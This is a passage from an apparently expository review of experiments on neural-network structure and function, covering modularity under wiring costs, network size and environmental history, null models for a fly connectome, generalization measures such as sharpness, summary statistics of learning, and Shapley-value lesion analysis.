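The random networks and the indivisible task are good evidence that some modularity comes with sparse wiring. But networks were more modular on the divisible task, so the structure of the task also contributes. The experiment with biased mutations rules out one alternative explanation, but it can't show the effect of sparse wiring alone because the networks did not become sparser.

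### Whether the modularity was useful

Modularity that arises from a connection cost could still be useful. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found networks throughout this space that solved the retina task perfectly, so the task does not require modularity. However, the networks that solved it with the lowest connection cost were highly modular. If performance includes connection cost, modular networks are among the best, but this could be because they are sparse.

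Evolution also found good solutions more reliably with a connection cost. The median network evolved with the cost answered every pattern correctly, while the median without it scored 98%. Obtaining 50 perfect networks on this task took 110 runs with the cost and 320 without it. The researchers suggest that sparse networks were easier to optimise because they had fewer connections to adjust.

They then moved perfect networks to a new environment, where the network had to report a pattern on either half rather than on both. Networks with a connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. For the reverse move, they took 12 generations rather than 222.5. Evolving with a connection cost therefore sped up adaptation, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from modularity, because the networks also differed in sparsity and the cost still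 applied after the move.

Clune and colleagues considered calling this modularity a "spandrel", biologists' term for a side effect of selection for something else. They suggest instead that the connection cost may produce the first modules, after which selection for rapid adaptation can increase modularity further. This would explain how selection for adaptability could begin, since it needs some modularity to act on. Their results are consistent with this, because combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

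A connection cost alone does not explain the pattern in bacteria. A cost that was the same in every habitat would tend to make all the networks more modular, so some other difference would have to account for the correlation with habitat. Parter and colleagues' and Clune and colleagues' explanations could therefore both be right. In simulated gene networks, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that sparse wiring strengthened the increase in modularity that other mechanisms produced. Random disturbances to the networks' starting states had a similar effect.

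### Separating modularity from hierarchy

Penalizing connections also produces *hierarchy*, in which small modules combine into larger ones. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, evolved networks to solve logic problems made up of smaller problems. Networks evolved with a penalty on connections were more hierarchical and more modular, and they solved more of the smaller problems along the way.

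Across networks, the share of smaller problems solved correlated at 0.96 with hierarchy and 0.87 with modularity. Hierarchy and modularity also correlated at 0.92 with each other, so these figures are weak evidence of which one matters. Mengistu and colleagues therefore added a treatment that selected for good performance, little wiring and low modularity, much as Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity.

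The resulting networks were no more modular than those that evolved for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the smaller problems and adapted faster to a new task. These advantages therefore did not require greater modularity. The experiment does not show that modularity is useless, because it did not compare networks that differed only in modularity.

The networks in the new treatment were still under pressure to keep wiring costs low, so sparsity could explain their faster adaptation. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity might account for some or all of the benefit of modular, hierarchical networks. A better test would compare modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections and total wiring cost.

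### Modular structure without specialised modules

People often value modularity because they expect each module to do a different job. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this by fixing the modular structure before training and measuring what each module learned to do. This let them vary structure directly, whereas in bacteria the causes of the correlation between habitat and modularity remained uncertain.

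Their networks had two recurrent modules of n neurons each. In the basic design, each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. This task suited specialised modules especially well, because each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, whether that digit was odd or even.

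Every neuron connected to all the others in its own module. Between the modules, only a fraction p of the possible connections existed in each direction. For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is the share of connections that fall inside modules, 1/(1 + p), minus the half expected there by chance. It is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between modules disappear.

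Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- *Probing*: They froze the trained network and trained a separate network to identify each digit from the activity of one module.
- *Ablation*: They trained one readout to identify the digits from both modules, then silenced one module and measured the loss of accuracy for each digit.
- *Correlation*: They kept one digit the same, varied the other and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

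They rescaled each measure so that 0 meant no link between a module and a digit and 1 meant the strongest possible link. A module's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

where F₀ and F₁ are the values for the two modules. For example, suppose a probe can identify a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5. One module has a specialisation of 0.4 and the other has −0.4, which gives F = 0.4.

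With 25 neurons per module, all three measures showed weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and a sharp rise only as Q approached its maximum. The way Q is calculated helps to explain this. Q stays above 0.4 with as many as 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is a lot of capacity for sending one bit. Reducing the number from 69 to 1 raises Q only from 0.40 to 0.498, so most of the change in communication that matters for specialisation takes place in the top fifth of the scale.

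Béna and Goodman then varied the networks' resources, inputs and design:

| What they varied | Effect on specialisation |
|---|---|
| Number of connections between modules | Higher with fewer connections; the main factor when each module saw only its own digit |
| Number of neurons per module | Higher in smaller modules; the main factor when both modules saw both digits |
| How often the two digits were the same | Lower when they were often the same |
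| Type of input | Higher when the modules saw letters from two separate sets than when they saw digits from the same set |
| Output | Higher when the modules shared one output than when each had its own and the more confident one decided |
| A layer of five neurons before the output | Higher with this bottleneck |

Modules specialised mainly when constraints forced them to. A large module that receives both digits can recognise both, so it need not specialise in one. Specialisation is also less necessary when the digits are often the same, because recognising one helps to identify the other. Networks with the same modularity Q can therefore differ greatly in how specialised their modules are, depending on the inputs and the resources available.

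The networks also became more accurate and less specialised as p increased. This correlation does not show that specialisation is harmful, because the extra connections give a network more parameters and more communication, which could raise accuracy regardless of specialisation. The experiment tests whether structure produces specialisation, not whether specialisation improves performance.

The ablation measure has a similar limitation, because it records how much worse a newly trained readout identifies the digits, rather than how much worse the network does its original task. A module may carry information about a digit that the network never uses, as Stroud and colleagues acknowledged for their decoders. The measures can also miss another kind of specialisation. When each module had its own output, one module often produced all the decisions while the other supplied it with context. The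 first module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised even though the two modules had different roles.

Specialisation also changed while a network was working. With a still image, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange a lot of information, then stayed level. With noisy images, each moment brought new evidence and specialisation kept falling. When only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialise in it. Measuring only at the end of a trial would miss these changes, and measuring before the modules communicate could make them look much more specialised than they are later.

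Béna and Goodman caution that their networks were small and had only two modules, and they mention studies of larger trained networks in which specialised functions appeared without modular structure. Modular structure may therefore be a weak guide to specialised function, and vice versa, although penalising connections often produced both together in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks.

Q can still closely track performance for part of a network's training. Shine, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, followed a small network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. At first, accuracy rose a great deal while Q hardly changed. In the middle period, Q and accuracy rose together with a correlation of 0.981. Later, Q fell while accuracy levelled off. Someone who measured only the middle period would probably conclude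 that modularity caused the improvement, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate whether or not one affects the other.

### Network size and the order of environments

Biologists have made a similar argument about brain size. Birds in changing environments tend to have larger brains. According to the *cognitive buffer hypothesis*, larger brains evolved to help animals cope with change. But large brains use a lot of energy, which may be harder to obtain when conditions vary. Large brains could instead have evolved in stable environments and later helped birds move into variable ones.

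In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) used simulated evolution to compare these explanations. Their agents searched a grid for food and avoided poison, using colour to tell the two apart. The colours changed with the seasons. In predictable environments, each season had its own fixed colours, while in unpredictable ones, every change introduced new colours. Agents could also learn during their lifetimes.

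Mutations could change the size of the networks, which the researchers measured as the number of connections plus the number of non-input units. Agents used energy at every step in proportion to this size:

energy used = 0.01 × (current size / size in the first generation)

A network twice as large as the original therefore used twice as much energy. Over a full episode of 100 steps, a network of the original size used the energy of one item of food.

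The researchers compared three evolutionary histories:

- *None*: The networks evolved with four seasons from the start.
- *Sudden*: The networks first evolved in a static environment with one season, then switched directly to four.
- *Gradual*: The networks began with one season and gained another every 100 generations until they had four.

They tested each history with both predictable and unpredictable changes, and did 20 independent runs of 1,100 generations for each of the six conditions. They measured final network size and how much more food than poison the agents ate. The food score did not subtract the energy the network used, so agents did not lose points for having large networks.

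When changes were unpredictable, networks from both the sudden and gradual histories ended up larger than networks that had four seasons throughout, and their agents performed better. When changes were predictable, only networks from the sudden history were significantly larger, and performance did not differ. The sudden and gradual histories did not differ significantly from each other in any comparison.

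Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large networks in changing environments mainly reflect earlier evolution in static ones. Networks with a static past shrank after moving to a changing environment but were still larger at the end than those without one. The researchers also report that selection favoured larger networks in static environments, but the evidence is thin because the rank correlation between size and generation was only 0.037. A safer conclusion is that networks roughly kept their size in static environments and shrank in changing ones.

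### Why the order is a causal test

Choosing the order of the environments makes this a causal test because the researchers set each population's history and the networks' features cannot influence it. In nature, an animal's brain may affect where it can live, so a survey of living birds would show the same correlation whether changing environments produced large brains or large-brained birds moved into changing environments.

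The two explanations make different predictions when researchers control the order of environments. If changing environments favour large networks, populations that have always lived in them should end up with networks at least as large as those of populations that arrived later. In the experiment, their networks were significantly smaller in three of the four comparisons and not significantly different in the fourth. All the populations finished in the same kind of environment, so the final environment cannot explain the difference.

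At least in these simulations, the agents' history caused the difference in network size, but the larger size did not necessarily cause the better performance. A period in a static environment could have produced better foraging rules or learning rates, which the agents then kept. It may have worked like the gradual curricula that Khajehabdollahi and colleagues used, in which networks first learned an easier version of the task. To test the effect of size, researchers would have to shrink the larger networks, or limit their growth during the static period, and see whether the advantage remained.

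The sudden history with predictable changes produced larger networks that performed no better, which also suggests that size is not always useful. The remaining size difference could be temporary too, since networks were under pressure to shrink and those with a static past had spent fewer generations under that pressure. A longer experiment could show whether the sizes eventually converge.

### Comparing real wiring with random wiring

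Claims about wiring are often based on comparing a network with a null model, such as the shuffled networks described earlier. The result depends on which properties the shuffled networks keep, and a poorly chosen null model can create a difference that has little to do with the feature being studied.

In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) built simulated agents with a simplified version of the fruit fly's *connectome*, the map of connections in its nervous system, and evolved them alongside agents with randomised wiring. The agents searched for food in four environments, which differed in whether a predator chased them and whether some of the food was toxic. Park ran the experiment with ten random seeds for 600 generations.

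Park randomised the connections in two common ways, and at the end, agents with the connectome's wiring were 0.22 units of fitness behind agents with one kind of random wiring and 0.20 behind agents with the other. Both methods had created shortcuts from smell to movement. They sent about 10.6% of the smell neurons' output directly to the neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the connectome. These shortcuts may explain the difference, rather than the fly's wiring being worse than chance, because an agent can do well in a simple foraging task by turning directly towards the smell of food.

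Park then randomised only the interior of the network and kept every connection from sensory neurons and to motor neurons. The advantage of random wiring largely disappeared. The connectome was ahead of one kind of random wiring by 0.002 and behind the other by 0.074, both within Park's equivalence limit of 0.10. The second result would not have counted as equivalent under a limit of 0.075. Park's main planned measure, fitness averaged over the whole run, had shown no significant difference between the connectome and any type of random wiring, so the dispute concerns only the networks late in evolution.

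Changing the null model shows that something about the sensory and motor connections mattered, but not what it was. Park therefore added shortcuts to the connectome. Its fitness rose by 0.44, with a gain in all ten seeds, and blocking its sense of smell did far more damage than before. Adding more shortcuts produced larger gains. As a control, Park rewired the same sensory and motor connections the same number of times without creating shortcuts. These networks did about as well as the original connectome, and the networks with shortcuts scored 0.60 higher than they did.

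These experiments provide much better evidence than the original comparison because they change the suspected feature and control for the rewiring needed to change it. They also show that the value of a shortcut depends on the environment and the rest of the network. Adding shortcuts helped the connectome both with and without a predator. Removing them from a randomised network reduced fitness by 0.43 when there was no predator and the food was safe, but made almost no difference when a predator chased the agent.

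## Whole-network measures that predict generalization or learning

Park could test the effect of shortcuts by adding them to the fly's wiring. Other features are harder to change in isolation because they depend on every weight in the network. This problem is common in research on *generalization*, the ability to handle examples that were not in the training data. Researchers in that field have trained thousands of networks and developed statistical controls to work out which correlations might reflect a cause.

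### The generalization gap and two measures

The quantity they try to explain is

generalization gap = (error on new examples) − (error on training examples)

A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images and 15% of new images has a generalization gap of 14 percentage points. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they differ mainly in the size of this gap.

One aggregate feature that might predict the gap is the *weight norm*, the sum of the squares of all the weights:

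weight norm = Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F²

Here W_l contains the weights of layer l. Larger weights let a network compute more complicated functions, so in theory they should make it more likely to fit accidental details of the training data.

Another is *sharpness*. Training moves the weights towards a *minimum*, a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. One version of the measure is

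sharpness = 1/α²

where α is the largest change one can allow in every weight, in whatever directions do the most damage, while keeping the training error at or below 10%. If the weights can change by 0.1, sharpness is 100. If they can change by only 0.01, it is 10,000.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) gives one reason to expect networks at flat minima to generalize better. Such a network stays accurate when its weights are stored with low precision, so it has a short description. In that sense it is a simple model, and simple models tend to generalize well.

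### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures. They varied seven *hyperparameters*, settings that researchers choose before training:

- the batch size, or number of images used for each update of the weights
- the learning rate, or size of each update
- the optimizer, or rule for calculating updates
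- the depth of the network
- the width of its layers
- dropout, which silences random units during training
- weight decay, which penalises large weights

Combining three values of each of the seven settings gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeating the experiment and adding a second data set, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), brought the total above 10,000.

They stopped training each network at about the same training loss. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap.

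To score a measure, they took every pair of networks and checked whether the one with the higher value also had the larger gap. Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / (all pairs)

so τ = 0.4 means that the measure ranks about 70% of pairs correctly.

A measure can have a fairly high τ without containing much information. Jiang and colleagues imagined one that perfectly reflects depth and is otherwise random. Because depth strongly affected the gap in their networks, this measure would have a τ of 0.362. They therefore also calculated τ within groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, averaged the results for each hyperparameter, and then averaged across all seven. This second score, Ψ, is only 0.11 for the depth measure.

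### Removing the influence of hyperparameters

Even when networks differ in only one hyperparameter, that hyperparameter can affect both the measure and the generalization gap, which could create a correlation between them. Suppose, for example, that researchers train 100 shallow and 100 deep networks and sort them by whether the measure is high or low and whether the gap is large or small.

| Networks | Large gap | Small gap |
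|---|---|---|
| Shallow, high measure | 64 | 16 |
| Shallow, low measure | 16 | 4 |
| Deep, high measure | 4 | 16 |
| Deep, low measure | 16 | 64 |

Across all 200 networks, 68% of those with a high measure have a large gap, compared with 32% of those with a low measure. But 80% of shallow networks and 20% of deep networks have a large gap, whether their measure is high or low, so the measure provides no further information about the gap once depth is known.

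Jiang and colleagues tested for this with *conditional mutual information*, which gives the amount that one quantity reveals about another when some third quantity is already known:

I(M; G | S) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_m,g p(m, g | s) · log₂[p(m, g | s) / (p(m | s) · p(g | s))]

In the example, M is the measure, G is the gap and S is the depth. The mutual information between M and G is 0.096 bits without conditioning on depth. M and G are independent given depth, so the fraction inside the logarithm is always 1 and the conditional mutual information is 0.

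In the real test, M and G record which network in a pair has the higher measure and which has the larger gap. Jiang and colleagues divided the information M gives about G by the uncertainty about G that remains given the known hyperparameters, to get a score from 0 to 1. They repeated the calculation with no hyperparameters known, with each one known, and with each combination of two known, and kept the lowest score. A measure therefore scores well only if it remains informative whichever two hyperparameters are known.

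| Measure | τ | Ψ | Lowest conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Sharpness | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.026 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
| True gap plus random noise of 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

The weight norm was hardly better than guessing. Sharpness did much better, especially in a version that lets each weight change in proportion to its size. In the strictest test, even this version removed only about 5% of the uncertainty, roughly as much as the true generalization gap would with random noise of 5 percentage points added.

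Spectral complexity depends mainly on how much each layer can stretch its input. Higher values went with smaller generalization gaps, even though the measure comes from a proven upper limit on the gap. Such a limit can be far above the actual gap and change in the opposite direction. Spectral complexity still has a higher information score than ordinary sharpness, because mutual information ignores the direction of a relationship.

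The test can't establish that a measure causes a smaller generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues assumed that hyperparameters affect generalization only through some measurable property of the network, but that property may not be the one they measured. Sharpness, for example, would still pass the test if it were merely correlated with the property that matters.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that three or more hyperparameters could together produce a correlation that remains after conditioning on only two. Jiang and colleagues could not condition on all seven, because this would leave no variation in the gap to explain. As with the maze networks, it would help to check whether the measure still predicts the gap among networks with identical settings.

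### Judging a measure by its worst condition

Averages can also hide conditions in which a measure is misleading. The Ψ of 0.406 for sharpness averages positive correlations for six hyperparameters with a correlation of −0.326 for dropout. Among networks that differed only in dropout, the sharper ones tended to have smaller generalization gaps, so choosing the less sharp network would usually favor the one with the larger gap.

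Dziugaite and colleagues therefore scored measures by their worst performance. They trained ten networks at each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). An *environment* was a pair of combinations that differed in one setting, such as a change from two blocks of layers to three with everything else the same. For each environment, they calculated

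sign-error = ½ · average of [1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

G and G′ are the gaps of two networks, one from each combination, and C and C′ are their values on the measure. The function sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction of change. The *robust sign-error* is the highest sign-error across all environments.

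Suppose one measure is wrong for 10% of the pairs in every environment, while another is always right in nine environments and always wrong in the tenth, where it has the relationship backwards. Both have an average sign-error of 0.1, so the average hides this difference, as in the ecological fallacy. Their robust sign-errors differ, at 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second.

All 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each had at least one environment in which it was wrong about every pair. Random guessing would be wrong half the time in any environment.

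This standard is severe because a measure fails if it predicts badly in even one environment. Its main benefit is showing researchers where to look for problems. For example, a version of flatness correctly predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five, and almost all its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. Some measures based on weight norms increased when small, shallow networks received more training data, although more data generally reduces the generalization gap. These measures had low average errors for changes in training-set size, so the averages would have hidden the problem.

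On SVHN alone, some measures, including the *path norm*, were right in every environment where depth changed. The path norm squares the product of the weights along each route through the network and sums the results. No measure was right in every environment, even on SVHN.

Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the generalization gaps were too similar to rank reliably, which left only 328 of the 4,000 environments that changed width. Jiang and colleagues kept such comparisons, so some of the weak correlations they found for width may reflect noise in the gaps. The two studies also used different hyperparameters, which may explain why some measures predicted the effect of depth well in one study and badly in the other.

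A measure could predict the generalization gap in every environment of interest without causing it. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a simple classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. When the classes are close together, the classifier needs larger weights, so the weight norm can indicate how hard the data are and help to predict error. But the norm has no functional importance in the finished classifier, because multiplying all the weights by ten changes none of its answers.

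### Changing sharpness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) made a similar argument about sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Many networks use *rectified* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged.

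A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the effect. If the unit's incoming weight w₁ is positive and its outgoing weight is w₂, the network outputs w₁ · w₂ for an input of 1. Suppose the correct output is 1.

| | w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1 | w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Weight norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Output after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 1.1 | 2 |
| Squared error after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.01 | 1 |

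The second network is much sharper, because the same change to w₂ causes 100 times as much error. But the two networks produce the same output for every input, so they must generalize equally well.

Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can make the curvature of the loss arbitrarily large at almost any minimum. They also examined a definition of flatness based on the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low. For these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

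This intervention on a trained network changes sharpness without changing performance, so sharpness defined this way has no functional importance of its own. It may still correlate with the gap, because ordinary training might rarely produce networks as lopsided as the second one in the table.

Measuring changes relative to each weight's size removes the problem in this example, because increasing both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.21 in either network. However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even measures unaffected by rescaling were poor indicators of generalization in modern settings. Sharpness correlated with the generalization gap in some restricted groups, such as one family of image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a particular combination of altered images. The correlation disappeared when the researchers compared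 all the models together. Within groups, it was much weaker for vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

### Training for flat minima

Researchers can also intervene on flatness during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did with selectivity. *Sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM; Foret and colleagues, 2021) searches for nearby weights where the loss is especially high, then updates the network to reduce the loss there. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that in practice SAM reaches solutions that perform well. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) cites many practical reports that reaching flatter minima improves generalization.

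This would be good evidence for flatness if the improvement came from lower sharpness. But *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or altered images often ended up at sharper minima, and that these could coincide with better generalization and robustness. SAM may therefore improve a network through some other effect on training. An experiment of this kind has to measure both whether performance improved and whether the intervention changed the feature in the intended direction.

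Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also trained networks on simple artificial two-class problems. Sharpness could increase when the boundary between the classes was tighter, even though the networks generalized perfectly. A sharp minimum may just mean the task requires precise distinctions, so comparing sharpness between tasks could be especially misleading.

A failed intervention would be hard to interpret too. Jiang and colleagues warn that adding a measure to the training objective can make training harder, which could cancel any benefit. Ordinary training may also already keep the measure low, and researchers cannot simply turn this tendency off for a fair comparison.

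Researchers still disagree about whether flat minima explain generalization. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that the usual flat-minima explanation is incomplete because it does not explain why deep learning needs large data sets. It also cites experiments in which flatness correlated with worse generalization. *Flatness and Generalization* reports that theorems linking flat minima directly to good generalization exist for only a few settings, such as two-layer networks. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) cites both Dinh and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Han and colleagues whose title calls flatness necessary.

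The evidence supports using sharpness to compare similar networks, after checking that it predicts generalization well for that type of network, but it does not support a general rule that flatter networks generalize better. Training methods designed to find flat minima can still be worth using even if the original explanation for why they work is wrong.

### When a few averages determine learning

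The case for aggregate features is much stronger when theory proves that they determine performance. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) reviews several such results. It defines *summary statistics of learning* as a set of quantities that is small compared with the number of neurons and sufficient to predict performance throughout learning.

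Their simplest example is a *perceptron*, a single unit with D inputs and a list of weights w. It learns to imitate a "teacher" unit with fixed weights w*. The inputs are random and independent, and each example is new. When D is very large, two numbers determine how well the perceptron performs on new examples:

Q = (1/D) · Σᵢ wᵢ² and R = (1/D) · Σᵢ wᵢ · wᵢ*

Q is the average squared weight, which is the weight norm divided by D. R is the overlap between the perceptron's weights and the teacher's. If both units answer only yes or no, according to the sign of their weighted sum, and the teacher's average squared weight is 1, a standard result gives

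error = (1/π) · arccos(R/√Q)

With Q = 1, the error is 50% at R = 0, 33% at R = 0.5 and zero at R = 1. Doubling all the perceptron's weights multiplies Q by four and R by two, so R/√Q and the error stay the same. The weight norm alone therefore gives no information about how well this perceptron generalizes. It is informative only together with R, which a researcher could not calculate without knowing the teacher.

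Q and R also determine how learning proceeds:

d(Q, R)/dt = F(Q, R)

Here t is the number of examples seen so far divided by D. The function F depends on the learning rate, the loss and the activation function. The equation is *closed*, meaning its right-hand side depends on the weights only through Q and R. Two perceptrons with the same Q and R therefore follow the same learning curve, even if their weights are different.

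A correlation cannot establish this, because networks with the same sharpness may differ in some other property that affects the gap, and one can never measure every candidate. Under its stated assumptions, the proof rules out any such property. Under the same assumptions, it also predicts what would happen if someone changed Q or R, including at values that no experiment has tried.

The equations also separate a feature's effect on learning from its effect on a trained network. Rescaling the weights of a trained yes-or-no perceptron does not change its answers. During training, however, an update of a given size changes the direction of the weight vector less when its norm is larger, so the norm can affect how quickly the perceptron learns.

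### Different networks need different averages

For a network with N hidden units that imitates a teacher with K units, Q becomes a table of the overlaps between every pair of hidden units, and R becomes a table of the overlaps between every hidden unit and every teacher unit. Together with the N output weights, this gives N + N² + NK numbers. A network with 1,000 inputs, three hidden units and a teacher of two units has 3,003 weights, but 18 numbers are enough to follow its learning.

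Reducing these tables to a single average would lose essential information. Suppose two networks and their teacher each have two hidden units. In the first network, each hidden unit matches a different teacher unit, while in the second, both match the same one. If each match has an overlap of 1 and all other overlaps are 0, the average overlap is 0.5 in both cases, but the second network has learned nothing about one of the teacher's units. An aggregate feature may fail as a predictor simply because it averages over a distinction that matters for performance.

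Very wide networks with several layers require other statistics. One is a table for each layer of how similarly its units respond to each pair of inputs, x and x′:

Φ(x, x′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ φᵢ(x) · φᵢ(x′)

where φᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i. Neuroscientists often use tables of this kind to compare brains with artificial networks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show that they are not enough to predict learning. One also needs a second table, G, which records how similarly changes in each layer would affect the output for the two inputs, and information about the network's current errors.

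The learning rule determines what goes into G. The standard version applies to gradient descent, in which each update follows the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Other rules need a table that compares their updates with those of gradient descent. One such rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Two networks with identical activity at some point in training could therefore learn differently afterwards if their learning rules differ.

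How researchers scale the weights and learning rate also affects whether the similarity tables of a very wide network stay fixed throughout training or change with the task. A network may therefore have learned something even if Φ has not changed.

Some seemingly important features don't affect these statistics. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues compared wide networks whose initial weights followed a bell curve with networks whose initial weights were all either 1 or −1. After training, the weight distributions still differed, but the similarity tables did not differ substantially. The theory predicts this because only the mean and variance of the initial weights matter when the layers are wide enough.

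The activity of individual units can also change without affecting Φ, as long as the overall similarities between inputs stay the same. Mean class selectivity could therefore rise or fall while Φ stayed constant. This may explain why selectivity is an unreliable guide to performance, although the image classifiers that Leavitt and Morcos studied do not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

The main assumption is that the units within a layer are statistically interchangeable, so averages can describe the whole layer and a large enough sample of units can represent the rest. It also implies that no single unit has much effect, since each contributes only 1/N of the average. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leaves out the brain's specialised cell types and spatial organisation. Trained artificial networks can violate the assumption too. For example, silencing the AlexNet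 unit for beds sharply reduced accuracy on bedrooms.

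## Every combination of lesions in a game-playing network

Single units can matter, as the AlexNet unit for beds does, but silencing them one at a time misses redundant units and makes a unit that only corrects a fault elsewhere look essential. Lesioning units in combination reveals both cases.

### A weak player with 19 neurons

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned a network that played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compressed each screen image into six numbers. The playing network received the numbers for two frames at once so that it could detect which way the shots were moving. It had 12 input neurons, one hidden neuron and six output neurons, one for each possible action, with 51 links between them. Simulated evolution had shaped both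 its wiring and its weights.

The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. It scored only 175 when noise replaced the game images, so it made some use of the images.

The researchers lesioned a link by stopping it from passing any signal, and a neuron by cutting all its links. They kept the weights fixed afterwards. Each network with a single lesion played 8,192 games.

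Of the neuron lesions, removing input −1 or −9 did the most damage. Most others had little effect, and removing neuron 4 or −5 improved the score. The most damaging link lesion cut the connection from neuron 0 to itself, through which the neuron inhibits its own activity. Yet lesioning all of neuron 0, which cuts that link and ten others, had almost no effect.

This odd result comes from the wiring of neuron 0, the output for doing nothing. Input −4 excites neuron 0, and the neuron's self-link normally keeps it too weak to win against the other outputs. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the self-link, neuron 0 won too often and the agent froze. When they also cut the link from −4, neuron 0's activity stayed low and the score recovered. Researchers call this recovery after a second lesion the *Sprague effect*, and first saw it in cats.

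Evolution could have solved the problem more simply by deleting the harmful link from −4. The self-link is therefore essential to this finished network but probably not to playing the game, because in a network that never had the harmful link, the self-link would have nothing to correct.

### The Shapley value and the interaction between two units

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns together. For a network, imagine starting with every unit silenced and switching the units on one at a time. Each unit changes performance by some amount when it joins, and this amount depends on which units are already working. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

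φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) + i) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here v(S) is the performance when only the units in S are working, Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that come before unit i in order R, and n! is the number of orders of n units.

Two units have only two orders. If unit 1 joins first, it changes performance from v(none) to v(1). If it joins second, it changes performance from v(2) to v(12). Its Shapley value is therefore

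φ₁ = ½ · [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(12) − v(2)]

The second bracket is the drop in score from ablating unit 1 alone. The values of the two units always add up to v(12) − v(none), the total effect of having both. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe their values as adding up to the intact network's score of 337, which assumes that a network with everything lesioned scores zero.

The *interaction* between the units is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects:

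interaction = [v(12) − v(none)] − [v(1) − v(none)] − [v(2) − v(none)] = v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

It is negative when the units are redundant and positive when they are synergistic. It equals unit 1's effect when unit 2 is present minus unit 1's effect when unit 2 is absent, so it has the same form as the feature-by-condition interaction, with unit 2 as the condition.

Two invented networks, each with two units, have an accuracy of 0.5 when neither unit works and 0.9 when both do. In the first, either unit alone is enough to reach 0.9, while the second needs both.

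| | Either unit is enough | Both units are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with neither unit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with one unit | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy with both units | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of ablating one unit | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Interaction | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Single ablation assigns no importance to the redundant units. It counts the synergistic units' contribution twice, because the losses from removing each unit alone add up to 0.8, although removing both loses only 0.4. The Shapley values divide the 0.4 correctly in both networks, but they are identical, so they don't show that removing one unit is harmless in one network and loses the full 0.4 in the other. The interaction distinguishes the two networks but doesn't measure how useful the units are. It would be 0 whether each unit added 0.2 independently or neither did anything.

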